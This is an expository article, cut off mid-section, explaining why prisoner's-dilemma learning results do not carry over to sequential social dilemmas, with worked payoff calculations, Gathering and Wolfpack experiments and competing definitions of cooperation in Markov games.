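# Why learning results for the prisoner's dilemma do not carry over directly to sequential social dilemmas

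## What has been shown for the prisoner's dilemma, and what does a Markov game add?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. It is the best-known example of a social dilemma, a situation in which players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied it for decades, mostly in its repeated form, and know a good deal about when self-interested players can keep cooperating.

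Most real dilemmas are more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma. Two fishing crews on one lake decide where to sail, how long to stay and how much to take, and each day's catch changes the stock for the next. None of their choices is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Computer scientists represent such situations as Markov games, in which the players' actions move the game from one state to another. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when it contains the same kind of conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. Results for the prisoner's dilemma do not carry over directly to sequential social dilemmas, because the proofs and experiments behind them use features of the simple game that a Markov game can lack.

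### One round

The payoffs below are for the prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced sequential social dilemmas. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

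Four letters name the outcomes from one player's side. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0, and T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator, is 4. A table of this shape is a social dilemma when it satisfies the following inequalities:

1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
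2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition rules out games in which the players would do best by taking turns to exploit each other. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes it as a preference for mutual cooperation over alternating between cooperation and defection. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 4, so steady cooperation yields more than alternating. The fourth condition creates the conflict and distinguishes three classic games. Only greed tempts a player to defect in Chicken, only fear does in Stag Hunt, and both do in the prisoner's dilemma.

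In a single round, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore *dominates*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does, in this table by exactly 1 each time. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that once the other player's choice is fixed, a learner faces an ordinary decision between two options, and the better option is the same whichever choice was fixed. A learner that tries both actions and keeps the better one will therefore defect, which is the right choice in a single round.

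### Many rounds

Repetition changes the game because players can respond to what happened earlier. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one round later, so a payoff $t$ rounds away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that there will be another round. It matters that the players don't know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in it. Defecting in the round before would then not change how the last round was played, so the same reasoning would apply to that round and to every earlier one.

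Three strategies appear throughout the literature:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the co-player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects, then defects forever.
- Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, starts by cooperating, keeps its last action if that earned a high payoff (3 or 4) and switches if it earned a low one (0 or 1).

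Grim trigger gives the cleanest demonstration that cooperation can pay. Suppose both players use it. Continued cooperation earns 3 in every round, and the discounted sum is $3/(1-\gamma)$. A player who defects now collects 4, after which both sides defect and the player collects 1 per round for good. Cooperation is worth at least as much when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P} \;=\; \frac{1}{3}.$$

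At $\gamma = 0.2$, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so the threat is too weak to deter defection. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 6 and 5, so neither player gains by defecting. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, a player who cooperates alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0.

Tit-for-tat punishes for one round at a time, so its co-player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. This earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of $4/(1-\gamma^2)$. With the present payoffs, alternating also stops being profitable at $\gamma = 1/3$, but the match with grim trigger is a coincidence of these payoffs. When Garrido-Merchán sets T to 5 and keeps the other payoffs the same, deterring defection takes a discount factor of at least 1/2 under grim trigger and 2/3 under tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat's punishment is milder.

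Against win-stay lose-shift, a player who defects once earns 4, then 1 while both players defect, and then both return to cooperation. Over those two rounds, defecting earns 4 + $\gamma$ and cooperating earns 3 + 3$\gamma$, so cooperating does at least as well when $\gamma \geq 1/2$. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding thresholds for a game in which cooperating costs the actor $c$ and gives the co-player $b$: $c/b$ for grim trigger and $c/(b-c)$ for win-stay lose-shift. The table above is that game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, with 1 added to every payoff, which does not change the comparisons.

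Tit-for-tat fails the test that Geng and colleagues apply, which requires every action a strategy prescribes, after every possible previous round, to be strictly the best one available. After a co-player's stray defection, tit-for-tat prescribes retaliation. Against another tit-for-tat player, though, retaliation sets off a run of alternating defections, and a patient player would do better to keep cooperating. Tit-for-tat therefore gives its co-player good reason to cooperate, but it is not the best plan for its own user after a stray defection. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls a strategy *nice* if it is never the first to defect, and calls a nice strategy a *partner* if it can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. The stricter standard of Geng and colleagues also covers behaviour after cooperation has broken down, where learners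 spend much of their time while they explore.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each submitted program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a player that moved at random. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that each game in the first tournament lasted two hundred rounds and that Axelrod repeated the whole contest five times. Tit-for-tat won that tournament, which had 14 entries, and then a second with 63. In the second, players did not know how long a match would last, only that it had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.997, far above any threshold computed here, so the conditions were very favourable to reciprocity.

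Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, roughly tit-for-tat with added ways of escaping mutual retaliation, won 31 per cent. Cooperation was high, averaging 75 per cent, partly because many entrants had read about the first contest and wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of flipping, tit-for-tat lost first place and cooperation fell to 65 per cent. In a tournament of 272 strategies, researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen by computer search, and the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. The tournaments are good evidence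 that reciprocity works among players inclined to reciprocate, but weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

Noise is the main reason later work turned to other rules. One accidental defection makes two grim-trigger players defect forever and two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. After the same accident, two win-stay lose-shift players defect together once and then resume cooperating. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* explains how generous tit-for-tat stops the alternating defections by sometimes cooperating after the co-player has defected.

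Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. Garrido-Merchán cites the folk theorem in the form that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1, the amount a player can secure by defecting. Repetition therefore leaves open which of many equilibria a pair of learners will reach.

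### Adding states

A Markov game, which game theorists usually call a stochastic game, takes the repeated game and lets the situation change. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953. The two-player version that Leibo and colleagues use has these parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$;
- a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal{A}_1$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$;
- a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$;
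- a reward function for each player, $r_i(s, a_1, a_2)$;
- an observation function $O(s, i)$, which determines what player $i$ sees of state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

At each step both players receive their observations and act at the same time. They collect their rewards, and the game moves to its next state. A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action for each observation, or for each history of observations if the player has a memory. The value of a pair of policies to player $i$, starting from state $s_0$, is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards:

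$$V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \dots\,\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$.

A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time. If the game has two players and only one state, which both can see, it is a matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

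Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built, is an example of a Markov game. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 for each apple they collect. Collected apples take some time to grow back. Each player has eight actions: four steps, two turns, standing still, and firing a beam. Two hits from the beam remove a player from the game for a while. The state includes the positions of the players and the apples, but each player sees only a window of the grid around itself. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The game has no payoff table, but it is still a dilemma if the long-run values of peaceful and aggressive policies satisfy the same four inequalities.

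### A repeated game as a Markov game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is also a Markov game, so the presence of a state cannot explain the whole difference. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) write it as one in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* by putting the players' memory into the state. If each player remembers one round, the game has five states: the start and the four possible joint actions of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first). A policy is then a list of five probabilities of cooperating, one for each state. The table below lists every strategy described so far that looks back at most one round, as well as Geng and colleagues' form of grim trigger, which cooperates only at the start and after CC. The last column gives the lowest discount factor at which neither of two players using the strategy can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation,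 under the payoffs used here.

| Strategy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Longer memories need more states. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives the count as $m^{2n}$ when two players each have $m$ actions and remember $n$ rounds. Excluding the opening rounds, the prisoner's dilemma therefore has 4 states with one round of memory, 16 with two and 1,024 with five.

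What makes the five-state game special is that its states differ only as records of the past. Write $a$ for the joint action and $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s entry in the payoff table. Then for every state $s$,

$$r_i(s, a) = u_i(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \text{ exactly when } s' = a.$$

Neither right-hand side contains $s$. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and leads to CC whether the players arrive from CC, from DD or from the start. They have the same actions and payoffs in every state, and nothing they do can change the payoffs available later. In a general Markov game, neither equation has to hold, so the reward for an action and the state it leads to may both depend on the current state.

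In the five-state game, the state matters only if a player chooses to act on it. If the co-player ignores the past, every state is worth the same, today's action has no effect on later rounds, and defecting earns 1 more in each round however patient the player is. Any incentive to cooperate must therefore come from the co-player's memory. In a general Markov game, it can also come from the environment. Geng and colleagues analyse a game with a productive and a degraded state, in which mutual cooperation preserves or restores the productive state and any defection leads to the degraded one. Two sufficiently patient players can stably cooperate in both states without looking at each other's past moves, which is impossible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. States can also work against cooperation, for instance when a defector can use the current state to disable the other player.

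### Learning to play

People designed the strategies discussed so far, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent learns its own policy by acting, observing the rewards and adjusting. Much of the theory is based on the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Against a grim-trigger player in state CC, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the Q-value is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, provided the agent plays optimally afterwards. These are the two sides of the earlier inequality.

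Q-learning estimates such numbers from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries one at random in order to explore. Policy gradient methods skip the detour through a table of values. They give the policy adjustable parameters, such as the five probabilities above or the weights of a neural network, and shift these in the direction that raises the expected return. In effect, actions that led to better returns become more likely.

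*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values, under certain conditions on the learning rate, when a single agent learns in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. When a second agent is also learning, the environment is no longer fixed, because each agent's improvement changes the other's circumstances. This problem is known as non-stationarity, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) states that most single-agent results no longer hold when several agents learn at once. A naive learner ignores the problem and treats its co-player as part of the environment.

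Researchers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent's training partner is a copy of itself or another learner of the same kind. Garrido-Merchán observes that self-play scores measure the pair's performance, so two agents may earn 3 per round together even though neither could protect itself against a defector.

Learning does not always lead to the same outcome, even in the prisoner's dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learners that end up in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on their learning rate and discount factor. Foerster and colleagues found that naive policy-gradient learners mostly defect in the five-state game, and they proposed opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what a learning co-player does next. The game gave them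 ideal conditions for testing this idea, because two lists of five probabilities determine the chances of moving between the joint actions, and a little linear algebra then gives each player's exact discounted return and the exact direction in which to improve it.

### What the matrix-game results assume

- The actions come with labels: a player cooperates by choosing C, while in Gathering, as Leibo and colleagues stress, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and no single step or turn amounts to it.
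- The payoffs stay the same from round to round, so a player who learns today what defection earns has also learned what it will earn next year.
- Consequences are prompt, in that a defection hurts the co-player within the round and can draw retaliation in the next, whereas *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes sequential dilemmas as ones where selfish acts pay at once and their effects on the group develop over a longer time.
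- Moves are visible, which tit-for-tat needs in order to have anything to copy, and which a player with a limited view of the grid cannot count on.
- Carrying out a choice takes no skill, although a defector in Gathering must first learn to aim the beam, so that an agent may fail to defect simply because it does not know how.
- Values can be computed exactly from a handful of probabilities, but once the policies are recurrent neural networks, as in the grid game to which Foerster and colleagues turned next, learners have to estimate them from samples of play.

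## What counts as cooperating when no action is labelled "cooperate"?

Because no single action in Gathering amounts to cooperating or defecting, Leibo and colleagues attach the labels to whole policies. Their definition of a sequential social dilemma starts from a Markov game and two sets of policies, $\Pi^C$ for cooperation and $\Pi^D$ for defection, with no policy in both. Take one policy from each set, $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$, and a starting state $s$. The long-run values of the four possible pairings then play the part of the four payoffs:

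$$R(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \quad P(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s), \quad S(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s), \quad T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s).$$

These are player 1's values, and the definition assumes that player 2 would get the same values if the roles were swapped. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting states, R, P, S and T satisfy the same four inequalities as in a matrix game.

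Researchers still have to decide which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. Leibo and colleagues use a measure of social behaviour with two thresholds. In Gathering, they measure aggressiveness, which is the number of times an agent fires its beam divided by the time both players are in the game. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, and policies above the upper one count as defection. If the thresholds were 1 and 5 per cent of steps, an agent that fired on 3 per cent of them would belong to neither set. Leibo and colleagues leave this gap on purpose because cooperation in such games is usually a matter of degree.

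In Clean Up, cooperating and defecting can differ only slightly in degree. Seven players collect apples that grow only while a river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, compared cooperative and defecting policies and found that both tended to clean the river, but the cooperators typically started at a lower level of pollution. Harvest, where players share apples that stop growing back if the group picks too many, lacks even a clear measure of pro-social conduct, according to *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019). The paper constructs one by scoring each apple an agent eats and giving the most recent apples more weight, though another analyst could reasonably have scored them differently.

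### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea in two grid worlds, Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack. Each player was a naive learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. The network's input was an image of the part of the grid the player could see, which reached 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. By default, the network had two hidden layers of 32 units and the discount factor was 0.99. Episodes in both games lasted 1,000 steps. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten during training.

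In Gathering, the experimenters varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player hit twice by the beam stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and when the rate of firing did change with further learning, it almost always rose.

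In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Defection is measured as 2 minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 0 for wolves that always hunt together and 1 for wolves that always hunt alone. Joint captures became more common when the bonus for them was larger or the capture radius was wider. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. They either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited beside it for the other. Both count as cooperation, although the individual actions have little in common.

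### From a Markov game to a payoff table

The definition calls for the values of fixed policies, and in a grid world nobody can calculate these by hand. Leibo and colleagues estimate them from play. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which they obtain as follows:

1. Train some agents in conditions that favour cooperation and others in conditions that favour defection. For Gathering, the first have plentiful apples and short removals, and the second have scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, the first have a wide radius and a large team bonus, and the second a narrow radius and a small bonus.
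2. Put the policies from the first group into $\Pi^C$ and those from the second into $\Pi^D$.
3. Fix the version of the game to be analysed, for instance one particular regrowth time and removal time in Gathering.
4. Draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, and play out the pairings.
5. Enter the rewards from each episode in the matching cell of a two-by-two table.
6. Repeat with new draws, averaging the results, until the cells settle.
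7. Check the four averages against the inequalities, then go back to step 3 for the next version.

Most versions of Gathering that were dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. The fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Mutual defection therefore gives a higher reward than being the only cooperator. Versions of Wolfpack included prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Some versions of both Gathering and Wolfpack were not dilemmas.

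Part of the matrix-game analysis does carry over. If two players each had to commit to one of the two policies for a whole episode, and the payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, defection would dominate exactly as it does in a single round. The table describes the players' incentives correctly, but whether a player can also use it to choose a strategy is a separate question. It also leaves out the chance to change course partway through an episode and the learning that produced the policies.

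Another difficulty with Step 1 is that an agent trained among plentiful apples may be peaceful because it never learned to aim, and the procedure would still classify it as cooperative. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) give some reassurance in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, where they kept the environment fixed and changed the agents' rewards instead. In Gathering, a defector maximised its own reward, and a cooperator maximised its own plus half of its co-player's. They mixed the two policies in different proportions to get a range of degrees of cooperation. They treat these degrees only as a ranking, so a policy with degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. When one player's degree of cooperation was fixed, the other earned more by cooperating less, but the two together earned more when both cooperated more. Gathering was therefore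 still a prisoner's dilemma with different learners and episodes of at most 100 steps.

### Defining a dilemma by total welfare

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines cooperation without behavioural thresholds. A pair of policies is cooperative if it maximises $V_1 + V_2$, the two players' combined value from the starting state. A social dilemma is then a game in which no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. If one player commits to always cooperating, the other can earn more by exploiting that player. Because the definition depends only on combined value, it makes no difference whether two wolves meet before the hunt or beside the prey, provided they earn the same total.

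Stag Hunt is a social dilemma under Leibo and colleagues' definition but not under Lerer and Peysakhovich's later one. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, mutual cooperation earns each player 4 and defecting against a cooperator earns 3. Leibo and colleagues count this as a dilemma because a player who expects defection has reason to defect. Lerer and Peysakhovich's test excludes it because mutual cooperation gives the highest total and neither player gains by leaving it. The versions of Wolfpack with a Stag Hunt table therefore qualify under the earlier definition, but the table alone would not qualify them under the later one.

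Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition also involves choices. It adds up the players' payoffs, which seems natural in a symmetric game. But they point out that people also care about how the total is divided, and an analyst who shares that concern needs a different objective. Their theory also assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that any of player 1's works with any of player 2's. This could fail in Wolfpack if one wolf waits beside the prey and the other waits at a meeting place, since each may have a sensible plan for cooperating and yet together they catch nothing. In practice, the welfare-maximising policies also have to be learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich approximate them by rewarding both agents for the combined payoff, and use them as one component of an agent that retaliates against defectors.

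Willis and colleagues combine the two approaches and extend them to any number of players. They keep two disjoint sets of policies and set three conditions. First, each player who switches from defecting to cooperating must raise the group's total reward, whatever the others do. Second, each player must get a higher reward by defecting than by cooperating against at least one combination of the others' policies. Third, every player must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.

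| Definition | What makes the game a dilemma | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | The payoffs of a cooperative and a defecting policy satisfy the four inequalities from some starting state | A measure of behaviour, its thresholds, and how to train the policies |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | No welfare-maximising pair of policies is an equilibrium | The measure of welfare, and what the policies can observe or remember |
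| Willis and colleagues | Cooperating always raises the total, defecting sometimes pays, and all prefer mutual cooperation | The two sets of policies and the measure of welfare |

Recent usage is closer to the second and third rows. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which everyone gets less when players follow their individually best policies than under a cooperative joint policy, which a single defector could exploit. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives a narrower description, in which the harm to the group comes late. Gathering hardly fits that description, because a player who removes a rival does the harm at once and collects the extra apples afterwards.

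### Larger networks, opposite effects

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents' networks more hidden units, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Someone who had only the empirical payoff matrices would expect agents to behave alike in the two games wherever both are prisoner's dilemmas. Plots in a companion article, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), show that agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were. In Wolfpack, they made fewer lone captures.

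Leibo and colleagues explain both results by arguing that defection is the more complex policy in Gathering and cooperation is the more complex one in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples peacefully while paying almost no attention to the other player. To defect, it has to track a moving rival, turn towards it and hit it twice, which a small network may never learn to do. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while a cooperative one has to adjust its movements to where the partner is. Extra network capacity helps most with the more complex policy. This explanation fits both results, although Leibo and colleagues did not measure the difficulty of each policy separately.

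This effect could not arise in a matrix game, because choosing D is no harder than choosing C. Changing the payoffs in the matrix would not fix this, because they describe what two agents receive once they have learned their policies, and an agent cannot benefit from a high-payoff policy it is unable to learn. In a sequential dilemma, agents have to learn whether to cooperate and how to do it at the same time. Cooperating and defecting may each involve a coordination problem. In a narrow corridor, for example, standing aside and blocking a rival both take timing.

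A third experiment supports the same conclusion. Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience, a million transitions instead of 100,000, defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues attribute the drop in Gathering to practice against the other player, which improves evasion more than aiming. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

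### Why patient agents defected more

The effect of the discount factor is the hardest to reconcile with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience helps cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) finds the same effect in language models that play a repeated donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. Most of the models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. But Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack.

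For Gathering they suggest that the reward for defecting comes late. A player must first spend time on the attack and only afterwards has the apples to itself. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how patience can then favour aggression. Suppose that an attack costs 5 steps of gathering worth 1 unit each, and that a successful one brings 1 extra unit per step for the next 25 steps. Attacking pays when

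$$\sum_{t=5}^{29} \gamma^t \;>\; \sum_{t=0}^{4} \gamma^t.$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, a player gains 1.63 from attacking and loses 3.36, so an impatient player leaves its rival alone. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it gains 21.13 and loses 4.90. The gain and loss are equal at about $\gamma = 0.87$, and above that the player attacks. When apples are very plentiful, attacking brings no extra income, because the apples grow back faster than one player can pick them. Consistent with this, Leibo and colleagues found that even their patient agents did not learn to defect under such conditions.

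The calculation includes no retaliation. In the repeated game, patience helps only because players can retaliate, which requires them to remember what their co-player did. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose their actions from the current image alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that in their own two test games, agents that see only the current screen cannot maintain cooperation, because the screen does not show how the partner behaved earlier. Much the same probably holds for Gathering, where a player who fired a hundred steps ago looks like one who never fired. The 2017 result comes from a setting where patience still raises the value of delayed gains but players face little future punishment, so it does not contradict the theory of repeated games.

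Lerer and Peysakhovich note that equilibria of constant defection remain when agents are given a memory, and that even in the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, these equilibria can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative ones do.

The suggestion about delayed rewards works less well for Wolfpack. Waiting for a partner postpones the reward, so by the same reasoning patience should have made the wolves more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues offer no separate explanation. Perhaps a higher discount factor also makes learning harder, since the agent has to estimate the consequences of its actions over a longer period, and the lone-wolf policy is easier to learn. Their experiments do not test this.

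Patience need not favour defection in every Markov game. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) studies games in which the harm from selfish conduct comes late, which it calls intertemporal social dilemmas. In its examples, versions of Clean Up and Harvest, the rewards of cleaning or restraint also come late, so a patient agent has at least some reason to cooperate that an impatient one lacks. In a matrix game, all the payoffs of a round arrive together, so neither action is rewarded later than the other.

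### Unwilling or unable?

All these effects come from small networks and a learning method from 2017, and there seems to be no published replication of the results on patience or network size. Wang and colleagues confirmed the payoff structure of Gathering but did not test the effect of patience or network size. The closest thing to a replication of both games is *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a student project at ETH Zurich by Ji, Qin and Lei (2023), which is modest evidence. They rebuilt Gathering and Wolfpack with somewhat different rules and trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. They were studying a planner that gives agents extra rewards for cooperating. The planner brought cooperation to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not increase cooperation in Wolfpack and did not work in Gathering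 either. They also found that networks without memory failed to learn an effective policy, so some apparently social outcomes in these games may depend on the learner's architecture.

Newer algorithms have not solved the general problem. Mohamed and colleagues report that independent learners still fail to cooperate in newer games of this kind, including Clean Up. In their main experiments every agent saw the full state, so a restricted view cannot be the only cause. But the agents may fail because cooperating does not increase their reward or because they never discovered how to cooperate, and a low score is consistent with both explanations.

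Willis and colleagues trained PPO agents on a curriculum that began with one player and added the others gradually. In Commons Harvest, a version of the shared-apples game, the agents continued to do well with two to four players but stripped the patches bare with five to seven. They had already learned to harvest sustainably, but the incentive had changed, since whoever picks an apple keeps all of it while the whole group bears the loss of regrowth. When Willis and colleagues made the seven agents share their rewards, so that each kept about 29 per cent of its own, the group's results recovered.

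Agents scored poorly in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, because of a learning problem, although the rules and the low scores suggest a similar conflict of interest. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, and a green one gives 2 divided equally among all five, or 0.4 each. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Agents that trained with all five players from the start ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Willis and colleagues found that each agent would generally have done better for itself by cooperating, because the green mushrooms that grow back also reward it when other players eat them. The agents did not learn this with PPO because the benefit arrives many steps later, through other players' actions. The curriculum solved the problem by starting with a single player, which receives the full 2 from a green mushroom and so learns to prefer green before other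 players join and split the reward. Sharing rewards after that brought no improvement. The game also fails Willis and colleagues' definition of a dilemma, since the group's total was highest with one defector among the five.

Automating part of the task is another way to separate willingness to cooperate from the ability to do the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did this with eight language models in a game where agents need pieces of information that others hold. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, so the game is not a social dilemma, but the method could be used in one. In one condition, the software made all the requests and the models only decided whether to answer. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the models had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 15 per cent of the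 achievable tasks in the first condition and 95 per cent in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 86 and 26 per cent. So o3 failed mainly at helping, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at requesting pieces and submitting tasks. The separation is imperfect, because answering many requests may itself take some skill. The smaller o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, but completed only 17 per cent of the achievable tasks when the requests were automated.

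## How do changing states alter the incentive to cooperate?

Even an agent that knows how to cooperate needs an incentive to do so. In a Markov game, that incentive can come from how an action affects the next state. This effect can be strong enough to remove a dilemma or create one, so the stage game (the immediate payoffs in a single state) does not determine whether the whole game is a social dilemma.

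### When every state is a prisoner's dilemma

The two-state game of Geng and colleagues has a good state A and a bad state B. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b_A$ in state A or by a smaller amount $b_B$ in state B. If both players cooperate, the next state is A, and if either defects, it is B. Both $b_A$ and $b_B$ exceed $c$, so each stage game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets $c$ more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

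Suppose that both players always cooperate, in either state and whatever happened before. To test whether this is stable, it is enough to ask if one of them could gain by defecting once and then returning to cooperation. If a single defection never pays, no longer series of defections pays either. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the values of continued cooperation from each state:

$$V_A = b_A - c + \gamma V_A, \qquad V_B = b_B - c + \gamma V_A.$$

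Cooperation leads to A from both states, so the two values differ only in the current benefit, and $V_A - V_B = b_A - b_B$. A player who defects saves $c$ now but begins the next step in B instead of A. Cooperating is therefore strictly better when

$$\gamma\,(V_A - V_B) > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b_A - b_B}.$$

The comparison is the same in both states. In A, a player cooperates to keep the good state, and in B to restore it.

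The prospect of the bad state deters defection only if $b_B$ is far enough below $b_A$. Let $c = 1$ and $b_A = 3$. If $b_B = 1.5$, the threshold discount factor is 0.67. At $\gamma = 0.8$, cooperating in the good state is worth 10 and defecting once is worth $3 + 0.8 \times 8.5 = 9.8$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 4 and 4.25, so defecting is better. If $b_B = 2.5$, defecting saves 1 but lowers the next benefit by only 0.5, so no discount factor is high enough to deter it.

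The long-run payoffs of two fixed policies, always cooperating and always defecting, change in the same way. These are the values from the good state at $\gamma = 0.8$:

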